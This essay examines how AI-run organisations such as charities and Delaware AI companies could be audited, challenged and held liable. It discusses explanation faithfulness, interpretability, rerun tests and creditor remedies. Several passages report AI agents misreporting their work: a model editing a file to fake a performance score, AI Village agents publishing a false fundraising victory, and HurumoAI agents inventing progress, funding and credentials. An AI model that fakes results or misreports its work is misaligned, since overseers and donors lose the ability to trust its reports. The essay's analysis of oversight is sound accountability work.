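These results make explanations look worse than they are. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict its decision in a similar case. For example, they gave a model a patient's description and asked whether he or she had heart disease. They then showed a second model the diagnosis and had it predict what the first would decide about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

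The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the second model guesses correctly 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the explanation has raised accuracy by 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30 per cent of the possible improvement. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, this share ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that they contained some information an outsider couldn't have worked out.

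However, between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled every model trying to guess. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve into four women. It let the car carry on, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

A regulator reviewing 10,000 refusals could use explanations that are informative on average. They might show that the agent was turning down schools because of their size, which the charity never intended. But the Northfield school has only its own explanation, and can't tell whether that one is misleading.

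### Reading a model's internal states

Interpretability researchers try to recover a system's reasons by examining the numbers a model computes between the input and the answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a method called the Jacobian lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the method finds the internal pattern that tends to make the model use that word later, averaged over a thousand sample texts. Researchers can then rank the words by how closely their patterns match the model's internal state at any point.

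Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens's list included "spider", a word that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. This is better evidence of a cause than a chain of thought is, because the researchers changed the pattern and observed the effect on the answer. The lens can also reveal misconduct. During a pre-release audit, Claude Opus 4.6 edited a file to fake a performance score, and "manipulation" appeared on the list as the model typed the false figures.

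An investigator who applied the lens to the refused application might find the words "rural" and "risk". But the lens lists words without showing how they relate. The model might have treated rural schools as a risk, or registered that rural children were at risk of going hungry. Gurnee and colleagues also say that some lists make no sense to a human reader, and that the lens can miss ideas that have no single-word name.

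A more serious limit is that much of what a model does bypasses the patterns the lens reads. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then named the language as French, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. A preference for applications in formal English might be similarly automatic, and the lens could then miss it. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that their method is enough by itself to detect misconduct.

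Investigators also need access to a model's internal states. Anthropic has published code for examining these states in open-weight models, but only the provider of a closed model can examine that model's states.

### Rerunning a refused application

Outsiders can learn something about causes without looking inside the model at all, as long as they can run the agent again. They change one fact in the application and see whether the decision changes. Because models choose words partly at random, a single rerun proves very little. Suppose an auditor runs three versions of the Northfield application 1,000 times each, and gets these invented results:

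| Version of the application | Approvals in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| Original: 60 pupils, Northfield | 120 |
| 200 pupils, Northfield | 130 |
| 60 pupils, Southfield | 310 |

The agent's stated reason for refusing the school was that it had too few pupils. But more than tripling the number of pupils raises the approval rate by only one percentage point, which could easily be chance. Changing the school's district to Southfield raises the rate by 19 points, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The auditor can be confident that the district affects the agent's decision on this application, and has good reason to doubt the agent's explanation. With only 20 runs of each version, the margin of error would have been about 25 points, too wide to rule out chance.

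The test doesn't prove that the district caused this particular refusal. In every 100 runs, the agent refuses the Northfield version about 88 times and the Southfield version 69 times. If changing the district to Southfield never turns an approval into a refusal, the district made the difference in about 19 of the 88 refusals, or roughly one in five. The agent would probably have refused the school anyway. It also approves the school's unchanged application about one time in eight.

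The test also doesn't show why the district matters. Northfield might flood every spring, which would be a sensible reason to hesitate before building there, or the model might associate the district with an ethnic group. The auditor could add a sentence about flood defences and run the application again, but only if someone thinks of that possibility. Changing one fact at a time can also miss overlapping causes. If the school has neither running water nor a safe road, either problem might be enough for a refusal, so fixing only one would not change the decision.

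Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated a similar test for job, loan and university applications. One language model suggested facts that might affect decisions, and software produced pairs of applications meant to differ in only one of those facts. The researchers compared decisions across hundreds or thousands of applications, which can reveal a pattern that rerunning a single application can't. They then checked whether the chain of thought had cited the fact as a reason.

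All seven models tested were influenced by factors that their stated reasons mostly left out. These factors shifted approval rates by about 1.5 to 6 percentage points, and the gender and race effects favoured women and minority applicants. Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one, citing the applicant's debts, and approved the other on the ground that good credit outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In the cases where the decision changed, only 12.4 per cent of its responses cited religion.

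The researchers also checked the method by secretly instructing a model to be biased in 40 ways, and the method detected 34 of them. They note that a shift in approval rates isn't necessarily unfair. Edited applications can also differ in more than the intended fact, and a quality check removed 42 per cent of the suggested facts, partly for this reason. The seven models are older than those a charity would probably use now, but the method would work on newer ones.

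An applicant usually can't run such a test, because it requires the same model, instructions and other data that the agent had. The charity could run it on request or let an auditor do so. But if the charity let applicants rerun their own applications without limit, they could keep changing the wording until the agent approved.

### Checking the procedure instead

Some scholars doubt that looking inside a system is the right aim. In *Seeing Without Knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford (2018) set out ten limits of transparency as a way to hold algorithms to account. Among them, people can see a system without understanding it, an organisation can bury the important parts in a mass of other material, and disclosure achieves little if the people who receive it have no power to act. Ananny and Crawford suggest examining the people and institutions around the software as well as the software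 itself. In the charity's case, that would mean asking who chose the model, who wrote its instructions and who gains from its decisions. The answers are probably easier to recover than the model's reasons, but the refused school would still want to know what to change in its application.

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposes checking for "procedural regularity", which means that an organisation announced a set of rules and applied them consistently in every case. The charity could publish a fingerprint of its model and instructions before applications opened, and later show that it had used both for every school. This would rule out a secret exception for a trustee's friend without requiring anyone to explain how the model works.

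In a blog post, also called *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), Kroll and colleagues suggest that policymakers think about "invariants", facts about a system that stay true whatever the input. For the charity, one might be that the model never receives the name of a school's district. An ordinary program could delete the name from each application, and an auditor could confirm this by reading a few lines of code, which would be much easier than working out how the model had used the name. The model might still infer the district from other details, such as a river mentioned in the headteacher's letter.

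A procedure can be consistent and still unfair. If the model marks down schools in Northfield, it may do so every time, and the charity will have kept its promise to assess all schools in the same way. The approach also depends on how specific the rules are. An auditor can check whether a decision followed the rule "fund schools with at least 50 pupils and running water", but "fund the most deserving schools" leaves almost everything to the model. More specific rules make the charity's decisions easier to check, but the charity then has less use for an AI agent's judgement.

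### Presuming what an agent knew and intended

Courts often have to decide what somebody knew or intended. *Accountable Algorithms* asks how anyone could judge the intent of software. Section 81-103 of the Delaware draft avoids the question by presuming that an agent and its company know any fact that the agent holds or could derive from its "structure, abilities, and training". It also presumes that the agent intended its own acts and any consequences an ordinarily prudent person could reasonably have foreseen.

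Suppose the kitchen charity is a Delaware AIC, and its agent receives an email in June warning that a builder uses unsafe wiring. The agent hires the builder in July, and the new kitchen catches fire. A court would presume that the company knew about the wiring, so nobody would have to show that the email had influenced the model. The court would also presume that the agent had intended the fire if a prudent person could have foreseen it. These presumptions would help an injured person a great deal, because the evidence about the agent's reasoning is unreliable.

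The presumption of knowledge may go too far, because a model trained on much of the internet could derive an enormous number of facts, including obscure building rules that no human manager would remember. The presumption of intent has a gap because it mentions the agent but not the company. A court would probably treat the manager's intent as the company's under ordinary legal principles, which the draft preserves, but this is not explicit in the section.

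It also doesn't say how a company could rebut either presumption. Elsewhere in the same section, outsiders are "deemed" to know what is in a company's public filings, so the weaker word "presumed" for the agent suggests that a company could offer evidence against the presumption. The obvious evidence would be a chain of thought that never mentioned the email. Because of the experiments with planted hints, a court should give that omission very little weight.

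The presumptions would help the Northfield school less. A court could presume that the agent meant to refuse the application and leave the school without a kitchen. But discrimination cases often depend on the reason for a decision, and presuming that the agent intended the consequences doesn't establish that it refused the school because of the district. The school would still need something like the rerun test to show that.

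### Human boards also invent reasons

Defenders of AI-run organisations can fairly object that people don't know their own reasons either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them.

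People sometimes explain choices they didn't make. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the researchers secretly swapped the photographs before asking for a reason. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps, and many of those who missed a swap gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected.

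The members of a charity's board may therefore be wrong about why they refused a school, and they are harder to test than an AI agent. Economists have tested employers by sending them matching job applications under different names. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) found that applicants with white-sounding names got about 50 per cent more replies than those with Black-sounding names. But a board would remember an application, so nobody can test it by submitting the same one 1,000 times. An auditor could do this with an AI agent, provided that somebody keeps the model and lets the auditor use it. In this respect, the agent could be easier to hold to account than a human board.

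The usual reply is that people can be questioned and punished. A regulator can compare a board member's answer with his emails, other members' recollections and his votes on similar schools, even though questioning doesn't give the board member better access to his own mind. The prospect of having to answer can also improve the decision. Reviewing the research, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock (1999) concluded that people think more self-critically when they know beforehand that they must justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. If they find out only after deciding, they tend to defend what they have done.

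An AI agent will also answer questions at once, but its answer is new text generated from whatever the log contains, and the provider may have replaced the model since the decision. The agent also would not suffer personally for a bad answer. The objection about human boards is therefore a good argument against demanding perfect self-knowledge from an AI, but a weaker one for leaving people out, because much of the value of questioning a board comes from what its members stand to lose.

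Under Bovens's test, an organisation must also justify its conduct, which is slightly different from reporting what caused it. If a trustee tells the Northfield school that the charity doesn't fund kitchens for fewer than 100 pupils, the school can check whether any school below that size got a grant, and can apply again when it has grown. The charity has committed itself to a reason that others can hold it to, whatever happened inside the model. An agent could write the same sentence, but the school would need to know that the charity would follow it when deciding the next application.

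## Whether anyone checks the open records

To find out whether the kitchen charity follows a rule it has announced, somebody has to compare the rule with the next round of grants. People who think open records are enough usually assume that somebody will make the comparison because the records are open to everyone. The closest thing to a test of that assumption with AI agents is a pair of charity fundraisers that agents ran in public.

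### The AI Village fundraisers

The AI Village is an experiment in which several AI agents, each with its own computer, work together in a group chat while anyone can watch online. In April 2025 its organisers told four agents to choose a charity and raise as much money as they could. The agents worked for about two hours a day over 30 days, according to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*. They raised $1,984, of which $1,481 was for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium.

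On 2 April 2026 the organisers gave the same task to newer agents, which chose Doctors Without Borders (MSF). Donors paid the charity directly, so the agents never held any money. AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can for it* (2026) reports a final total of $510 from 17 donors. The campaign's page on a donation site, *AI Village Turns 1*, shows $505 from 16 people. The agents' tracker combined donations from that page and MSF's own site, so the other $5 may have come through MSF's site.

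In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) attributes the fall in donations mainly to a less enthusiastic audience. Most of the 2025 donations came from people who were following the agents and could join the chat to help them. In 2026 only agents could post there, and an AI-run fundraiser was less of a novelty. The agents also did most of their publicity on sites for other AI agents, such as ClawPrint, where Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. The explanation is plausible, but the models, the chat and the charity all changed at once, so nobody can say how much each mattered.

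Losing the audience also meant losing people who might notice mistakes. In 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted an email thanking donors and made up an address to send it to. A person had to point out that the address didn't exist.

### A wrong total in plain view

The 2026 agents aimed to beat the 2025 total, which they put at $232. That figure came from one agent's page and was less than an eighth of the real total.

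The agents took more care over the current year's figures. On 7 April Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) reported $115 from three supporters and linked to a public tracker and a machine-readable file. The tracker took its totals from the donation sites, so anyone could check what the campaign had raised so far. Readers couldn't use it to find out that the agents had the wrong figure for the previous year.

The agent gemini-3-1-pro then published the false claim in a post titled *VICTORY! We Beat the $232 Benchmark for MSF!*, which said the campaign had reached $235 and beaten the previous year by $3. The post is undated, but it mentions that it is Friday, and the running totals place it on 10 April. The agent repeated the claim in a second post, *WE DID IT! $232 Benchmark Crushed*. Nobody commented on either post.

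On 14 April Adam, one of the organisers, told the agents the real total. In *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!*, gemini-3-1-pro then prominently corrected the claim, but the second victory post still repeated it in June. The correct figure had been public all along. Tekofsky's article about the first campaign has "$2,000" in its title, and a summary on the AI Digest website gave the exact total in January.

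AI Digest's account of the correction is a summary written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the AI agents in the campaign, and carries a warning that it might contain inaccuracies. According to the summary, the agents had been working with the wrong figure "for weeks", but the campaign was only twelve days old. The organisers don't read the whole record themselves. They have relied on automatic summaries since 2025, when they had 60 hours of footage from five channels and no practical way to analyse it all.

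One uncorrected boast about a small fundraiser is limited evidence. Nobody lost money, and a reader had little reason to look up the previous year's total. Outsiders did catch other mistakes. A supporter called Minuteandone noticed that some links were cut short, and complained that a thank-you letter generator was misleading because the agents hadn't written the letters. Anyone using the site could see those faults, but the $232 looked fine unless the reader compared it with another page.

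People also check the records when something annoys them. After an AI Village agent sent the software engineer Rob Pike an unwanted email thanking him for his work, Pike complained publicly, and another programmer, Simon Willison, investigated what had happened. A wrong total that makes everyone involved look good is unlikely to annoy anyone into checking it.

### Invented progress at HurumoAI

The journalist Evan Ratliff had a much stronger reason to check. In June 2025 he began building HurumoAI, a start-up staffed by AI agents, to see whether they could run a company. The agents built a working app that browses the web on behalf of people tempted to procrastinate and emails them a summary. They also reported work that nobody had done.

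In Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, Ratliff describes agents phoning him unprompted to describe a day's work they had made up. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that Ash, the chief technology officer, once told him in detail that mobile performance had risen by 40 per cent, although no development had taken place. It also reports that Kyle, the chief executive, claimed the company had raised a seven-figure investment.

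False statements lasted because each agent had a document recording what it had said and done, which the system drew on in later conversations. Ratliff explains in Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026) that when he asked Kyle about himself, the model made up a Stanford degree and jobs at two earlier start-ups. The system saved the answer in Kyle's document. The next time someone asked, the model repeated the Stanford claim from the document, which added another entry.

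Kyle's memory eventually ran to about 300 pages. If Ratliff had published it, a reader would have found the Stanford degree mentioned repeatedly and might have taken the repetition for confirmation. To learn that the claim was false, the reader would have needed an outside source, such as Stanford's records.

Ratliff found the inventions by constantly checking whether the work existed. He estimates that about 10 per cent of what the agents told him was made up, but this is an impression and can include only the inventions he noticed. His interviews describe the checking in general terms, so it is hard to say how long a false report usually went unnoticed.

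The agents were poor at checking other people's work. According to Masters of Scale's *Can an AI agent be your CEO?*, Megan, the agent who managed the company's human intern, would praise work the intern only claimed to have finished. Ratliff blames this on training that makes chatbots eager to please.

Few outsiders could have done what Ratliff did. He had access to everything, spoke to the agents regularly and knew what the company was supposed to be building.

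### The DAO's published code

Published code might attract better readers than a progress report, especially when the code controls a lot of money. In May 2016, The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum, raised about 12 million ether, then worth roughly $150 million. Its token holders were supposed to vote on which projects to finance. The code was public, and the developers had paid a security firm to review it.

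Several people warned about flaws in The DAO before anything went wrong. On 27 May the researchers Dino Mark, Vlad Zamfir and Emin Gün Sirer called for a moratorium because they thought its voting rules encouraged bad decisions. On 9 June Peter Vessenes, a blockchain entrepreneur, described a different kind of flaw, which affected many Ethereum contracts. The DAO's developers found it in the code that paid out rewards. On 12 June one of them, Stephan Tual, announced that no money was at risk because the rewards part of the fund was empty.

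The flaw was that the contract sent a member's withdrawal before reducing the member's balance. On Ethereum, the recipient of a payment can be another program, which runs as soon as the money arrives. An attacker could therefore write a program that requested another payment each time one arrived.

Suppose a member requests their balance of 100 ether. The contract sends it, and the member's program immediately makes a second request. The contract hasn't yet reduced the balance, so it pays another 100. After 20 requests it has paid 2,000 ether to someone who was owed 100. The real attack was more complicated, because it used the procedure that let members split off and form a new fund, but it depended on the same mistake. The developers had overlooked that this procedure called the faulty rewards code.

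On 17 June an attacker took about 3.6 million ether, worth some $50 million to $60 million. People watching the blockchain noticed within hours, but they couldn't simply switch the contract off, and a proposal to change it needed at least two weeks of debate. Volunteers later used the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether to safety.

The new fund's rules prevented the attacker from withdrawing the money for about a month. This gave Ethereum's developers time to write a new version of the blockchain's software that moved the ether to a contract where investors could reclaim it. Most of the network adopted it on 20 July. A minority refused because they believed nobody should rewrite the ledger, and kept the original blockchain going as Ethereum Classic.

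The DAO is therefore a poor example of open records going unchecked. Experts read the code, warned people and described the kind of flaw the attacker used eight days before the attack, but they didn't find every place where the code was vulnerable to it, and the fund had no quick way to act. Reviewers now check for this flaw routinely, but a small charity's contract is still unlikely to attract as many expert readers as a fund holding $150 million.

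### How many members take part

There is no good count of how many members read a DAO's records, but researchers have counted how many vote. Balietti and colleagues report one estimate that average turnout is about 6.3 per cent, compared with 70 to 80 per cent in traditional corporations. Another study found that active voters had fallen to between 1 and 2 per cent of eligible voters in the latest votes it examined.

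The comparison with corporations is slightly unfair to DAOs, because professional fund managers cast many of the votes at a large company on behalf of small investors. Voting is also only a rough measure of how many members read proposals, since some read a proposal but don't vote, and others vote without reading it. But it would be surprising if many more people studied the payments than voted.

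Small donors have a sensible reason not to check the records. Suppose someone gives $50 to the kitchen fund when it holds $100,000, and spends an evening finding that the agent overpaid a builder by $5,000. If the fund recovers the money, her share of the benefit is $2.50, and the rest goes to people who did none of the work.

Large holders have more reason to pay attention, and they dominate the voting. In a study of 342 DAOs cited by Balietti and colleagues, voters who each held more than 5 per cent of the votes on a proposal together controlled 76.2 per cent of the voting power. In about 66 of 872 DAOs in another study, the founders, developers and other insiders had enough votes on average to decide the outcome alone. Large holders and insiders are probably the best-informed readers of the records, but they may prefer to profit from what they learn. The study of 342 DAOs found that people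 who managed proposals earned 9.5 per cent more than the market by trading on inside information.

An attacker can also exploit a short objection period. In April 2022 someone stole $182 million from Beanstalk, a DAO, by borrowing enough tokens to approve a proposal that handed over its funds. The rules required the attacker to submit the proposal a day in advance, but nobody stopped it.

Balietti and colleagues suggest that AI agents could solve the turnout problem by watching for relevant proposals and voting according to each member's preferences. Turnout might then approach 100 per cent without any more people reading the proposals.

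### What public documents reveal about checking

A reader who finds a mistake also needs a way to question it. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about AI agent systems to see what outsiders could learn from them. Forty-six were research papers, and the rest were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Shi and DiFranzo checked whether each document clearly described various functions, and found that it was much easier to see what an agent could do than how anyone could challenge or repair the result.

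| Function | Clearly described | Partly described |
|---|---|---|
| The tools the agent uses | 40 | 15 |
| Monitoring or records of its actions | 37 | 23 |
| A pause for review before an important action | 6 | 40 |
| An independent check | 4 | 36 |
| A way to undo or repair the result | 2 | 38 |
| A way for people to challenge it | 1 | 28 |

Only one document clearly described a way to challenge a result, and it was about contestable AI in general, not a working agent. Many others mentioned human review or feedback without explaining when it happened or whether a complainant would get an answer.

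These are counts of documents, so they don't show how many systems lack the safeguards. One person did most of the classifying, and there were no second person's results to compare. Many of the research papers also had no reason to discuss complaints. Still, a donor would have to rely on documents like these to find out how to object. The problem is worse for people who never chose to use the agent, since a school that the kitchen charity had turned down might not know which entry in the agent's log to ask about, or even that an agent had made the decision.

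### Who could be paid to look

If volunteers are unlikely to read the records, somebody could pay for the work. An auditor is the obvious candidate, but the organisation being audited normally chooses and pays the auditor.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally hired their own auditors, who reported that 7 per cent of the factories broke the limit on particulates. The true figure was 59 per cent. The researchers then randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories reduced their pollution.

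Pollution readings are easier to verify than an AI agent's choice of builder, but the reform would work quite well for AI-run charities too. They could pay into a fund, and the regulator could assign the auditors and recheck a sample of their work. The auditors would also need to visit some of the kitchens.

Watchdogs and journalists don't depend on the charity for a contract, but they need money too. Some charity-rating bodies charge approved charities to display a seal, which gives the raters a reason to keep those charities happy. Journalists prefer large or surprising scandals to something like a $5,000 overpayment for a school kitchen. A reward for each error found would attract people whom a salary wouldn't, but someone who found a flaw like The DAO's could make far more by stealing the money than from any reward a charity could offer.

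Employees also do a lot of checking in ordinary organisations, at no extra cost. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17 per cent of them, compared with 10 per cent for auditors. An organisation that replaces its staff with agents loses people who might have questioned why the same builder kept winning contracts. Andon Market still has human workers, but a charity that consists of an agent and a treasury contract may have nobody inside who could report suspected fraud.

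Another AI system could read every entry for very little money, though nobody seems to be using one to monitor DAOs yet. The main worry is that it would make the same mistakes as the agent it was checking. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Shashwat Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models used as judges tend to favour models similar to themselves, and that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. The company that sells the agent might also sell the checker, which would give it an interest in reporting no problems.

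Shi and DiFranzo don't automatically count a second call to the same model as an independent check. They want organisations to publish who or what does the checking, what evidence it uses, how that differs from the agent's evidence, and what happens if the check fails. At HurumoAI, a second AI that read only the memory document would probably have confirmed Kyle's degree, even if it ran on a very different model, while one that could query Stanford's records might have found that the claim was false.

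### How to measure detection

Paying auditors to search a set of records would show what a search can find, but not whether anyone looks without being asked. To test that, researchers would have to put known errors into live records, tell nobody where they were, and wait to see whether anyone reported them.

With the organisation's consent, researchers might plant 50 errors in its open records over a year. Some could be as simple as a total that doesn't add up. Others should require a second source to detect, like the $232 or a report of building work that never happened. They would keep a sealed list of the errors, correct each one after a fixed period and avoid any that could misdirect a payment.

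The most important result would be the share of errors found in time. A late discovery may be useless if the money has gone, so the deadline should depend on the error. If the kitchen fund's contract waits seven days before paying a builder, a false invoice counts as caught only if someone notices it within those seven days. A false public claim should count as corrected only when the correction reaches the places where the claim appeared. The organisers of the AI Village told the agents the truth about the $232 within four days of the victory posts, but one of those posts was still wrong two months later, so by that standard the error had still not been corrected.

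The researchers should also record who found each error. Errors found by outsiders would support the case for open records, but the organisation's own staff might have found the others even if the records were closed. The researchers should record false alarms too, because a charity that received 500 mistaken complaints for every real one would soon stop reading complaints.

Planted errors could also help estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose outsiders find 10 of 50 planted errors and 6 real ones. If real errors are about as hard to spot as planted ones, outsiders are finding a fifth of them, so there were probably about 30 originally and 24 remain. With only 50 planted errors, the detection rate would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, so the true number could be quite different. The estimate would also be too low if the real errors were better hidden,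 as deliberate fraud usually is.

A fair test would also plant similar errors at ordinary charities that publish annual accounts and employ people, then compare how many each group caught before the deadline. Open records might work well for catching wrong sums, which software can check, but poorly for catching invented kitchens, which a cook or site manager would notice on the first day.

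## Who can obtain a remedy, and from whom

A donor who discovers that her charity paid for a kitchen that didn't exist can get the money back only if she has a right to complain, someone is obliged to answer her, and there is still money to recover. Donors often don't meet the first condition, because the law doesn't let them sue. A builder with an unpaid bill can easily sue, and so can a neighbour whose workshop burns down, but the organisation may not have enough money to pay the neighbour.

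### Donors after a completed gift

When someone gives the kitchen charity $10,000, the money becomes the charity's. If the AI agent wastes it, the law usually treats the charity as the victim, so any compensation goes to the charity and the donor has no claim of her own. In *Carl J. Herzog Foundation v. University of Bridgeport* (1997), the foundation had given money for nursing scholarships, and the university later closed its nursing school. The foundation alleged that the university had mixed the gift with its general funds. The state's attorney general could have sued, but Connecticut's Supreme Court held that the foundation lacked standing because it hadn't reserved a right to enforce the gift's terms.

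This rule spares charities from fighting thousands of donors who each dislike a different decision. A large donor can avoid the rule by negotiating an agreement that requires the charity to return the gift if it misuses the money. In many American states, a person who sets up a charitable trust can also go to court to enforce it. Anyone a charity deceived into giving can sue for fraud, but a lawyer would cost far more than a $50 donation.

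Escrow protects only the money that the contract hasn't yet released. If a contract releases $10,000 in four equal stages and the donor discovers the fraud after two, she can withhold $5,000. For the $5,000 already paid, she is in the same position as any other donor.

In the United States, state attorneys general enforce charity law on the public's behalf. They can demand records, sue careless directors, and ask a court to close a charity and give its assets to a similar one. They don't have to act on a donor's complaint, and they have few staff. *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (Lott, Boris and colleagues, 2016) reports the equivalent of 355 full-time employees regulating charities in the states. California's attorney general can give a private person permission to sue in the state's place, which helps donors who can afford lawyers.

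In England and Wales, the Charity Commission normally advises people to complain to the charity first. The Commission takes up serious matters, such as large losses or harm to the people a charity helps, and won't overturn a lawful decision just because a donor disagrees with it. Under the Charities Act 2011, it can open an inquiry and, if it finds misconduct or a risk to the charity's property, suspend trustees, appoint an interim manager or order a bank to hold the charity's money. Trustees and other people "interested in the charity" can also go to court, usually with the Commission's permission. A past gift may not make a donor "interested", because courts look for a stronger connection to the charity than an ordinary member of the public has.

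These powers protect charities' money better than they compensate donors. They also depend on somebody who can carry out an order. A bank can freeze an account, but if the kitchen charity keeps its money in a treasury contract, the Commission would have to find whoever holds a key that can block payments. An interim manager without such a key could do very little.

### A school that the agent refused

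The Northfield school has even less to rely on than the donor. It has never given the charity money or signed a contract with it, and a charity that awards grants at its discretion doesn't owe a grant to any particular applicant.

If the agent refused the school because of its pupils' race or religion, discrimination law might provide damages or an order to stop, depending on the country and the type of funding. If the charity was ignoring its stated purposes, a regulator could step in. But if the agent misread the application, the school needs somebody to reconsider it, which a court won't normally order.

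Under the Delaware draft, the school wouldn't count as a counterparty, so an AIC that turned it down wouldn't have to tell it where to complain.

### An unpaid builder

A builder owed $30,000 for a finished kitchen can sue the AIC for breach of contract. The AIC might reply that its agent had no authority to sign. According to *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, in the newsletter The Innovation Attorney, a court would look at what the company's documents allowed the agent to do and what the company had led the builder to believe. Even if a private rule limited the agent to contracts of $20,000, a builder who didn't know about the limit could probably still enforce one for $30,000.

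Accepting a copy of the operating agreement can be risky for the builder. Under section 81-103 of the draft, an outsider who receives the agreement counts as knowing everything in it. An AIC could therefore email the builder a 60-page agreement and later rely on a spending limit on page 47.

The builder would have to sue in the Court of Chancery, however small the bill, and couldn't use Delaware's cheaper court for claims of up to $25,000, where people often appear without a lawyer. If the AIC is closing, it can give known creditors as little as 120 days to submit a claim. If it rejects a claim, the creditor then has 90 days to sue.

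### A neighbour injured by a fire

Suppose the agent hires an incompetent electrician, and the new kitchen catches fire and causes a neighbour $500,000 of harm. The neighbour had never dealt with the AIC, so she could not have checked its finances or refused its terms.

She could sue the AIC, the electrician and perhaps the maker of the wiring. She could also sue the AIC's owner for the owner's own carelessness, since section 81-302 preserves that kind of claim. For example, if the owner let the agent hire electricians without checking that they had licences, she could argue that this was negligent. She would have to prove it, and the owner would say that it had left such choices to the manager, as the law intended.

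It isn't clear where someone injured in a fire at a kitchen the AIC commissioned would have to sue. The rule sending disputes to Chancery covers anything "in connection with" a test transaction, which might include the fire. Chancery normally sits without a jury, and injured people often want one. If the fire happened in another state, the injured person could probably sue there, and The Innovation Attorney notes that scholars are asking whether other states' courts would respect the owner's protection.

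### A $500,000 harm and a company with $150,000

Suppose the secretary of state has set the AIC's minimum capital at $100,000. The AIC has $150,000 in the bank and no other assets, and its only debt is the $30,000 it owes the builder.

Section 81-102 of the Delaware General Assembly's draft sets four conditions for an AIC to be "adequately capitalized". Its assets must exceed its liabilities and minimum capital combined, and its cash must at least equal the minimum capital. It must also be able to stay in business and pay its debts on time, and have enough capital for the kind of business it does. An AIC with $150,000 in assets, all of it cash, $30,000 in liabilities and a minimum capital of $100,000 meets the first condition by $20,000 and also meets the second. The other two conditions require judgement, and if the AIC meets those too, it is adequately capitalised.

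Then a court orders the AIC to pay the neighbour $500,000. Its liabilities rise to $530,000, so it now needs assets of more than $630,000 to pass the test, but it still has only $150,000. The draft gives two answers about who bears the shortfall.

The first is in section 81-303, which shields the owner. The AIC's debts belong "solely" to the AIC. As long as the AIC was adequately capitalised when the agent acted, a claimant can't hold the owner liable by arguing that the AIC was merely the owner's tool or agent. The AIC had enough capital when the agent hired the electrician, so the owner pays nothing more. The neighbour and the builder share $150,000 and get about 28 cents for each dollar the AIC owes them.

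The second answer is in sections 81-402 and 81-403. The owner "must" add money whenever necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalised, and a creditor can enforce this duty on the AIC's behalf. After the judgment, the AIC is short by just over $480,000. If the owner has to pay that in, everyone gets their money and the AIC still has its minimum capital.

| | If the shield prevails | If the duty to add capital prevails |
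|---|---|---|
| The owner pays in | Nothing more | Just over $480,000 |
| The neighbour receives | About $141,500 | $500,000 |
| The builder receives | About $8,500 | $30,000 |

These figures leave out legal costs and the AIC's annual tax, and assume that creditors share equally. The owner might also close the AIC and argue that a company with no future doesn't need minimum capital. In that case $380,000 would be enough to pay the creditors.

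### Which reading a court might prefer

Zeberkiewicz, the drafter, told Spotlight Delaware (2026) that an AIC would protect its owners "like any limited liability company", which supports the view that owners are shielded from liability. If owners always had to make up a shortfall, the AIC would give them hardly any protection, and there would be little point in listing fraud and lawbreaking as exceptions.

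The Delaware Code's *§ 18-303. Liability to third parties* (2023) gives an LLC's members a similar shield, but they generally owe the company only what they have agreed to contribute. The AIC draft adds a continuing duty that creditors can enforce. Its capital test also counts contingent liabilities, meaning debts that depend on a future event such as losing a lawsuit, so an actual judgment against the AIC should presumably count too.

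A recent Chancery case shows that creditors can use this kind of duty. In *Hassanein v. NTO Fund I* (Laster, 2026), a man lent about $1.9 million to an LLC that he and a friend had set up. The LLC's agreement required the friend to contribute enough money within six months for the company to repay the loan, but he never did. The lender sued under a law that lets creditors enforce a member's promised contribution, and the judge refused to dismiss the claim. However, the friend had agreed to cover one known debt, whereas the AIC draft would impose a duty to cover debts of any size. Such claims can also be slow. The loan fell due in March 2022, and by August 2026 the lender had won only the right to continue his claim.

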